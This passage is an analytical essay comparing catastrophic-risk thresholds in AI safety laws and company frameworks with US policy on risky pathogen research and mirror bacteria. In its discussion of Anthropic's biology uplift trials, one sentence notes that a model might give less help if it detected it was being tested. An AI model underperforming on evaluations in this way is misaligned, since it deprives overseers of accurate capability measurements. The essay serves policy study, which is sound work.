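SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that sets their own thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and explains how they will reduce the danger. The $1 billion threshold does not determine which safeguard a developer should use. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a common standard. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, but these will check whether a developer has met the law's requirements, so a company with lax thresholds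 could presumably pass.

Severity directly triggers one duty, which is to report a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The developer must notify the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Regulators don't need a probability estimate for this because the harm has already happened.

### Definitions in Europe and at the companies

The EU's AI Act sets no casualty or dollar threshold for severe harm. It covers "systemic" risks, which are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the European market and can spread widely. That impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice, which helps companies follow the Act, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control;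 cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with smaller harms in other ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses California's phrase "foreseeable and material risks". OpenAI (2026) says the new document explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, and that the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation.

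Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta describe severe harm mostly in words. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to harm "at severe scale". Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* lists catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and the scenarios that could lead to them.

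| Law or framework | People | Money | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not specified |
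| Anthropic, weapons thresholds (April 2026) | No figure; COVID-19 as a comparison for the higher threshold | No figure | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, cyber and weapons thresholds (September 2025) | "Severe scale" | No figure | Not specified |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) | No figure | No figure | Not specified |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version of the year.

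If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times higher than California's for casualties and 200 times higher for economic damage. GovAI's $100 billion blackout would not reach OpenAI's figure for economic damage, although it might qualify if enough people died. At $10 million a death, 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $20 billion, so an event can meet OpenAI's threshold through deaths with a tenth of the harm it would need through economic damage.

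### Leaving persuasion out

Severity is one of five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities its risk framework covers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society has to deal with many of the problems persuasive AI would cause, but thinks this does not excuse OpenAI. He points out that the earlier version had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Such a model could plausibly cause very large harms through many small effects on people, which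 are hard to add up. The EU Code covers harmful manipulation, and a definition without a numerical threshold makes it easier to include such cases.

### Capability in place of likelihood

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on deaths or dollar losses. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks because they could be severe, but OpenAI strengthens safeguards when a model shows these abilities.

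Other companies do much the same. One of Anthropic's weapons thresholds depends on whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background. Meta's depends on whether a model would uniquely enable one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Anterola and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published company policies. Under the EU Code, companies must also define their risk levels by capability and may add estimates of risk.

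Capability therefore stands in for likelihood. A model that can do more of an attacker's work makes an attempt more likely to succeed, and evaluators can test what it can do. But a capability test doesn't measure how many people will try, or how well the company keeps them from using the model. A model that never leaves the company's computers and one that anybody can download may have the same capabilities but very different chances of misuse.

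Likelihood matters again when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At the High level, its safeguards against misuse must "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague" because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. A 90% effective safeguard might be sufficient if one group a year tried to misuse the model, but not if a thousand did.

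Google DeepMind's thresholds are an exception because they refer to "additional expected harm", which combines severity with likelihood. The company would need to estimate both to apply the thresholds literally, but they don't specify how much expected harm is too much. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Some capability thresholds have no severity figure. If AI systems automate AI research, developers might produce dangerous models faster than anyone can prepare for them, but nobody can yet model the resulting harm. Companies' thresholds for automated AI research instead concern the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold, which it clarified in April 2026, concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold, which a model would meet if it made progress at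 least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

### Should the amount of acceptable risk come first?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies should start by setting a risk threshold, which limits likelihood and severity together, such as a maximum number of expected deaths a year. The company would then use a risk model to identify the capabilities that would push risk past that limit, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities.

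As an example with invented numbers, suppose society will accept at most $100 million a year of expected damage from AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. If there are five attempts a year and each successful attack does $2 billion of damage, the highest acceptable chance of success per attempt is 1%. The company would then look for a test result that corresponds to a 1% chance and use that result as the capability threshold. If there were 50 attempts a year, the highest acceptable chance would be 0.1%.

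A company that starts from a risk threshold has to state how much harm it is willing to risk. People can then compare AI with other hazards and notice if the company is much stricter about one danger than another. If a company sets only a capability threshold, the threshold can be precise even if no one has explained why that level is right.

Risk estimates may be poor, so Koessler and colleagues don't want release decisions based directly on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also considers risk thresholds hard to apply reliably. Its members have an interest in thresholds they can test themselves, but the evidence supports them on this point. Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths from AI-enabled epidemics ran from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. If the limit were 10,000 expected deaths a year, his estimate could not show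 whether AI had passed it.

This uncertainty remains when a company converts a risk threshold into a capability threshold. In the example, a tenfold error in the number of attempts produces a tenfold error in the capability threshold. The conversion is still useful because the company can publish the calculation before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can dispute each number. A company that re-estimated the whole risk for every release would have more chances to reach a convenient answer.

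### A common threshold for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, tries to carry out such a conversion. They start from the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and look for a minimum that all three could share. To the usual product of attempts, chance of success and harm, they add a multiplier, s, for the way a company releases its model:

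added harm per year = s × sum over attack types of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if only vetted customers have access, and can be higher if people can download the model, which lets them remove its safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues divide an assumed $500 billion a year of cybercrime among ten types of attack. They then suppose everyone has access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. In this scenario, AI increases the number of attacks and, for the less skilled groups of attackers, the chance of success. They hold the damage from each successful attack constant, so all the added harm comes from a higher likelihood of successful attacks.

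The result is about $67.9 billion of added harm a year. To bring it below $1 billion, the company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. By this calculation, keeping the model inside the company is the only option that clearly meets the target. Vetting customers might also be enough, but independent auditors would have to measure how often attackers get past the checks.

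Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative. They chose most of the inputs themselves, including the release multipliers, for which they cite no source. The added harm is also proportional to the $500 billion baseline. If the baseline were $100 billion, the bottom of its 90% interval, the added harm would be $13.6 billion, and reducing access to about 7% would be enough.

The estimate ignores AI's help to defenders, which matters most for the phishing, email fraud and common malware that account for 73% of the added harm. But even if defenders cancelled out all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues are therefore more confident that the added harm from public release exceeds $1 billion than they are in any particular figure.

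That finding depends heavily on the $1 billion limit. The paper takes the figure from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, and compares it with a year's total from many incidents, a mismatch the paper acknowledges. One billion dollars a year is only 0.2% of the cybercrime in the paper's baseline. Almost any tool that criminals found useful would exceed the limit, so the result is weak evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe.

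The threshold Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a corporate network at a detectable rate. Testers would fix the amount of computing in advance, because models do better with more. No model before 2026 completed the whole attack, so they regard the first completions as a natural dividing line.

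Anterola and colleagues require the lower confidence limit on the completion rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run doesn't trigger the rule. With the statistical method they name, however, one success always puts the lower limit above zero, so the rule would trigger at the first success. For one success in ten tries, for example, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%. The number of tries also matters, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. A minimum rate, such as 5%, would keep a single lucky run from triggering the rule, but they prefer a line at zero because any other value is harder to defend.

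A shared threshold would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High after its tests and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack three times as often as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements. Anthropic could still restrict the model voluntarily.

### Why biology has no common threshold yet

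The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike, since all concern help for people with modest skills or resources. But Anterola and colleagues found no single biological test that covers a whole attack, still leaves room for models to improve, and has been checked by specialists outside one company.

A biological attack can be divided into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI models now get nearly full marks on questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. There is much less evidence on the physical stages, which are still the hardest to complete.

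Anthropic has come closest to testing the whole process, in trials where people wrote laboratory protocols with and without AI. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without AI. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model might also have given less help if it detected that it was being tested.

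There have been too few attacks to check any estimate against, so Anterola and colleagues describe only the evidence a threshold would need. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their answers. The threshold might trigger if AI doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulated cases, with the improvement concentrated in the stages that are now hardest.

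The last condition is debatable. When the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 0.1% chance of completing everything else. If AI makes the plan certain to be correct, the overall chance rises from 0.05% to 0.1%, which is still small, but expected deaths double. The case for concentrating on the hardest stages is stronger if most attackers could already plan well without AI, because AI could then do little to improve their planning.

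The proposed threshold is also meant for attacks that cause mass casualties, as the companies' thresholds are. The three state laws apply above 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a company could stay below the proposed threshold and still face a risk that counts as catastrophic under state law.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

Companies sometimes apply safeguards before a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold requiring them, a practice called *precautionary classification*. OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High level for biology in 2025, but applied that level's safeguards. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model met the lower weapons threshold.

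Requiring proof of safety rather than proof of danger means that weak tests favour stronger safeguards instead of release, which gives a company a reason to improve its tests. But safety can be hard to prove. A model that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

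In practice, companies sometimes keep a model at its current level despite doubts. Anthropic found it "less clear" that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fell short of its higher weapons threshold, but did not classify either as having crossed it. Under version 3.2 of its policy, a developer should make "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. This standard explicitly calls for a judgement about likelihood, but doesn't require a number.

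A company can keep applying a precautionary classification to models released after the one that prompted it. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic kept the lower weapons classification for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.5 as High for biology and presented its biological and cyber tests as ruling out the Critical level.

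Precautionary classification is easiest to defend for safeguards that a company can relax later, such as filters or customer checks. Permanently cancelling a model would need better evidence than this standard requires, because no developer can rule out every harmful use of a capable system.

### A $2 billion event and a $2 trillion event

SB 53 treats an incident that destroys $2 billion of property and one that destroys $2 trillion as the same kind of risk, but the two justify very different precautions. For example, a hypothetical safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk is worth buying against the smaller incident if the incident's annual probability is above 1%, and against the larger one if the probability is above 0.001%.

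A single severity threshold is defensible if it is used only to determine which risks a developer must examine. It is easy to understand, and any threshold will group some unequal events together. California also lets developers set several higher thresholds, and the legislature's stated intent is for them to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". However, a single threshold doesn't help a developer decide how strong a safeguard should be, and the companies' upper levels only partly fill that gap. Anthropic's upper level refers to much greater damage than its lower one, but OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels differ in what the model can do, not in how much harm would follow.

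The word "could" causes a different problem, because many ordinary tools, including search engines and chemistry textbooks, could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had this problem with its own wording. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, it acknowledged that its higher weapons threshold, taken "at face value", would already cover "many models" because they give significant help to experts. The company said this reading did not match the risks it was concerned about and that it would probably revise the wording.

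A threshold therefore needs a minimum level of plausibility. The state laws require the risk to be "foreseeable and material" and the model's contribution to be material. They also exclude information that people can easily get elsewhere, including most of what a model repeats from textbooks. OpenAI requires a danger to be plausible, but neither OpenAI nor the state laws specify a minimum probability.

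Lawmakers could reply that courts often apply words such as "foreseeable" without a number, and that a figure such as 1 in 10,000 a year would be false precision when nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of ten. A developer can still make its judgement easier to check without claiming to know the probability. It can describe who would misuse the model, which step of the attack they could not otherwise complete, and how the model would help. It can also state how likely the harm would have to be for its safeguard to be worth the cost. Critics could then dispute that account, or argue that the harm is clearly more or less likely than that.

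## Research categories defined by consequence: the case of enhanced pandemic pathogens

Since 2014 the US government has restricted research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Like the AI companies, it has had to act without a reliable estimate of likelihood, in this case how likely an altered virus is to escape from a laboratory. It now decides which experiments to prohibit mainly by their possible consequences.

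### The 2014 dispute over laboratory accidents

Around 2011, researchers created a strain of H5N1 avian influenza that could spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature, but critics feared the altered strain would escape. Several mistakes at federal laboratories in 2014 added to the concern. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a sample of a milder flu virus without knowing it was contaminated with H5N1. That October, the White House paused new funding for experiments that officials expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

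That December, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the danger. They started from a rate of about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in American high-containment laboratories. They assumed that one infection with a contagious altered flu virus had a roughly 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. On these figures, a year's work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic and an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths.

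Ron Fouchier, whose team in Rotterdam had done one of the H5N1 experiments, replied that the American records did not apply to his laboratory. His staff worked under stricter containment, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine would help stop an infection from spreading. After allowing for these precautions, he expected a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability is more than three million times as high as his.

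With the same death toll, the two likelihoods lead to opposite decisions. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures imply a pandemic that kills 20 million people, a loss of $200 trillion at $10 million a death. Using their estimate of the likelihood, a laboratory's research would have to be worth at least $20 billion a year to justify the danger. Using Fouchier's, about $6,000 a year would be enough. Giving the two estimates equal weight would still require benefits of $10 billion a year, because almost all of the average comes from the higher estimate.

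Each estimate had a weakness. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on accidents in laboratories that mostly did other work. Fouchier's figure is reasonable only if the precautions seldom fail together. The contaminated sample shows how they could fail together, since workers who don't know they are handling H5N1 have no reason to take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine.

More years of safe operation would not soon have shown how likely this work was to cause a pandemic. If 100 laboratories did it for 20 years and each had a 0.1% annual chance of causing one, there would still be about a 14% chance of no pandemic. Gryphon's analysis, which the government commissioned during the pause, could not provide a reliable absolute probability either.

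### Reviews from 2017 to 2025

The Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. Reviewers weighed the risks and benefits of each project without having to quantify the chance of an accident. Klotz and Koblentz considered the principles reasonable but thought the department could strengthen the review process.

The 2017 framework applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent. In 2023, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity warned that officials could therefore overlook dangerous research. In the earlier example of an uncontrolled pandemic, a pathogen with an R0 of 2.5 caused 7 million deaths even though it killed only one in 1,000 of the people it infected. Few doctors would call that pathogen highly virulent, so the framework might not have covered it. The board also wanted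 reviewers to consider what a project could produce rather than which laboratory method it used.

Other federal rules covered "dual-use" research, work whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) describes a version that already required a review of research that would make an agent more lethal or transmissible, or otherwise increase its harmful consequences. But the rules applied only to listed agents. The 2014 version covered 15 pathogens, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. A list is easy for researchers to check, but it can't include a virus that nobody has discovered yet or a harmless one that someone later makes dangerous.

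In May 2024 the White House combined the two sets of rules in a policy on dual-use research and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, although the policy was narrower than a proposal from the previous year. A summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health quotes specialists who considered the existing restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security" and expected the new ones to provide strong oversight. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research.

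The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such work.

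The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reproduces a definition from NIH's June 2025 notice, which covered research that makes an agent more transmissible or more able to cause disease. That wording doesn't distinguish a slight increase from a catastrophic one. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts had already complained that the order's vague terms could stop low-risk studies with large benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The replacement policy took more than 14 months.

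### The definition of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment falls into this category if it is meant to produce, produces, or has a substantial risk of producing at least one of seven outcomes. In general terms, these are a pathogen that does more harm, one that spreads or survives better, one that infects different hosts, one that weakens immunity or vaccines, one that resists treatment or escapes detection, a population that is more susceptible to infection, and the return of an extinct pathogen.

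The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which the government describes as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses for an important farm commodity. The consequences can also include an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

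The government sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. A bad winter of ordinary influenza can fill hospitals, so an experiment might qualify even if its worst outcome would be far milder than the pandemics Gryphon modelled. California's definition of a catastrophic AI risk at least lets a developer compare a modelled loss with a $1 billion threshold.

### Where likelihood comes back

The definition depends on likelihood in only some cases. A project meets the outcome part of the definition if it *seeks* a listed outcome, even if experts expect it to fail, or if it has already *achieved* one. A project with a *substantial risk* of a listed outcome meets it only if the outcome is probable enough, but the government does not specify how probable it must be.

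A further category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the same outcomes and the same kind of harm. The U.S. government says an experiment has the potential for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The experts don't need to be confident that the outcome will happen, but it doesn't count if they consider it highly unlikely, even if it is technically possible.

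These are judgements about the experiment's result, not about whether the pathogen will later escape. The expected harm from an experiment depends on

chance of producing a dangerous pathogen × chance of release × harm after release

The definition is based on the chance of producing the pathogen and the harm it could do. It leaves out the chance of release, which was the main point of disagreement between Fouchier and his critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby. Specialists are better placed to judge what an experiment will produce than whether the pathogen will escape, because they can compare the experiment with similar ones. The disadvantage is that an excellent laboratory and a careless one fall into the same category if they propose the same work.

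A review rule that excludes highly unlikely results can also exclude the worst ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one experiment has a 20% chance of producing a pathogen that would kill 10,000 people if it escaped, and another has a 0.5% chance of producing one that would kill 50 million. Reviewers might examine the first and exempt the second as highly unlikely to succeed. But if both pathogens were equally likely to escape once made, the second experiment would cause 125 times as many expected deaths. A better rule would lower the probability needed to trigger review as the potential outcome became more severe.

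### Prohibition or review

Agencies can't fund dangerous gain-of-function research, but they can fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research after an outside review. The researcher and a committee at the institution must first assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single national body of officials and specialists then makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days if feasible. The body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report every year on its recommendations.

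The reviewers must make sure that the project will not become dangerous gain-of-function research. The plan must therefore change the experiment to rule this out, rather than describe how to do the dangerous work safely.

In a footnote to its definition of the prohibited category, the U.S. government adds that some research will contribute to vaccines and other countermeasures, and that people should weigh this benefit against the potential harm. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the category. If so, applying the definition requires weighing benefit against harm, and someone has to estimate how likely the harm is. Otherwise, the weighing has little effect on prohibited work. Under the emergency procedure, senior officials may request a faster review when the benefits exceed the risks and the work is either critical to national security or needed to respond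 to a declared health or farming emergency, but the government doesn't state that such a review can approve prohibited research.

Researchers must also watch for unexpected results. If a funded project may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding and be ineligible for it for up to five years.

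The policy exempts most purely computational research, including software for designing new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes making the designed agent. The exemption makes little sense if we consider only severity, because a design and the finished pathogen could lead to the same deaths. It makes more sense if we also consider likelihood, since a design can't infect anyone until someone builds it.

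Better language models might remove part of that barrier. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND analysed the randomised laboratory trial of language models and found that the models often gave participants wrong advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The same list includes a proposal by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey that rules on dual-use research should reflect the risks from AI. The government has so far promised only a group to monitor the subject.

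A separate policy covers the step of turning a design into a pathogen. According to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, institutions with NIH funding have until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The same requirement will apply to benchtop synthesis machines from 11 October 2027.

### The autumn deadlines

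NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to establish the national review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Counting from 20 July, those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November 2026. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline, since another passage allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027.

In its list's entry on the policy, Harvard Medical School told institutions to keep watching for guidance and said that the research NIH had flagged remained on hold. The entry did not mention the review body. The list was last updated on 16 November, a day before the November deadline, so the omission is no evidence about whether that deadline was met. It is weak evidence about the October deadline, because a list for researchers might not report the body's creation.

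The delay matters because NIH will process the flagged projects only after both the guidance and the review body are in place. The suspension began in May 2025 as a temporary measure, but it had no fixed end date, and by mid-November 2026 it had lasted more than 18 months.

### Criticism of the policy

The American Society for Microbiology objects mainly to the breadth of the terms. It calls the line between the prohibited category and the reviewable one ambiguous, and warns that the ban will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks (ASM, 2026). For example, one reviewer might decide that an experiment with a 10% chance of making a virus more contagious has a "substantial risk" and prohibit it, while another might see only a "non-trivial likelihood" and let it go to review.

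Vague terms with heavy penalties can also stop research that the government never meant to prohibit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a laboratory would lose $10 million if it became ineligible for funding for five years. If the laboratory saw more than a 5% chance that a project worth $500,000 to it would bring that penalty, it would be better off dropping the project, even if the work was harmless.

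Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch, who thinks the policy could in practice be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Lipsitch has argued for tighter control for more than a decade, so his complaint is harder to dismiss as resistance to regulation. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thinks the policy is intended to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds.

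Other critics would rather make laboratories safer than prohibit the research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues for investing in facilities and training instead. This would reduce the chance of release, which is not part of the definition. His argument is strong if good laboratories can make that chance very small, as Fouchier believed, but weak if the Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate is closer to the truth. The old dispute therefore still matters, even though officials no longer have to settle it to apply the definition.

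Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital and argues that preventing outbreaks requires studying the most dangerous pathogens. Another specialist, Brenna Doran, asks what gap a new oversight committee would fill. The advisory board had identified such a gap in 2023, but filling it did not require a ban as broad as this one.

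The government replies in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health department's preparedness office. The summary describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones. It adds that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research, and that researchers may still develop essential medical products and countermeasures. One policy is simpler than several, but it is hard to call the standard clear when "substantial risk" has no definition. Agencies could answer much of the criticism by publishing examples of experiments that the policy covers and experiments that it does not.

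The claim about preparedness is harder to assess because the critics have not estimated the value of the lost research, so nobody can calculate a break-even probability for the ban.

The policy may still be too narrow because it controls only federal funding. A private laboratory that takes no federal money can continue the research, although doing so may affect its eligibility for federal funds later. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping such work completely would require a new law. The *Risky Research Review Act*, a related bill that reached the full Senate in September 2025, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

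### Mirror life

Another footnote to the 2026 definition counts creating "mirror organisms", which nobody has done, as enhancing a pathogen's harmful consequences. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

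In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to respond to mirror bacteria. Viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect them. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment without anyone being able to stop them. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund the work unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe.

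The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria gave no probability of a catastrophe, so their recommendation rests mainly on severity. But they offered more than the bare possibility of disaster, because researchers can examine the steps of their argument separately, such as whether an immune system responds to a mirror-image protein. Critics can also dispute individual steps, for example by arguing that a mirror bacterium might starve because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness. The scientists answered that some nutrients have no handedness and that bacteria can live on them.

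The case also comes closer than most to meeting Rawls's conditions for maximin. Nobody can assign reliable odds, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and avoiding mirror bacteria requires a fairly small sacrifice. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make them without creating a living organism, and the scientists wanted that research to continue. Since a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, a restriction would interrupt little existing work. Some of the scientists were still giving something up, because they had hoped to make mirror cells.

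A ban on all altered pathogens is harder to defend in this way, because researchers already use some of them to study diseases that kill people now. A ban on mirror bacteria would also sacrifice more if someone found an important use for them that mirror molecules could not serve.

### What AI regulators could copy

Defining a category by outcome would suit AI for the same reason it suits pathogens. Like a list of 15 pathogens, California's cut-off for training computation is easy to check, but it misses smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. A capability threshold is closer to the outcome regulators care about. The dispute over the 2026 policy suggests that regulators should publish worked examples with such a threshold, because developers may otherwise disagree about which models it covers.

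Independent review could also be applied to AI, especially to check developers who conclude that a rule doesn't apply to them. Under the pathogen policy, the national body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work falls outside the dangerous categories. Suppose AI developers filed 40 such statements a year and two were wrong. A random audit of ten would have about a 44% chance of catching at least one error, which might be enough to make developers more careful.

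AI developers could also adopt the duty biologists have to stop when an experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, before anyone is harmed. The state laws on AI, by contrast, require a report after a catastrophic risk has materialised. A developer could test a model at intervals during training, and pause and notify a regulator within 24 hours if the model unexpectedly crossed a threshold.

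Reviewing proposals in advance would work less well for AI than for pathogen research. A biologist's proposal names an organism and a planned change, so specialists can predict many of the results. A proposal to train a general-purpose AI model describes the data and computing power, but developers often learn what the model can do only by testing it, and users may discover more abilities after its release. Reviewers of AI would therefore have to rely more on repeated tests than on a written plan or a developer's initial promises.

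A ban would also do more harm in AI than in virology, because the model that could help an attacker may be the same one that helps programmers and doctors, whereas a ban on one experiment leaves the rest of virology intact. Regulators also have less leverage over AI. The pathogen policy works mainly by withholding federal money, but private companies pay for most of the largest models.

Mistakes with AI are harder to undo than mistakes with pathogens because an AI model is easy to copy. A laboratory that accidentally produces a dangerous strain can destroy its samples, and a thief would need to keep a stolen sample alive. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy perfectly. The difference is one of degree, since a published genetic sequence can't be recalled either, and an escaped virus makes its own copies. But turning a sequence into a virus takes laboratory skill, while running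 a stolen model takes only suitable computers. A rule requiring AI developers to stop after an unexpected result would therefore achieve little unless they had kept the model secure from the start of training.
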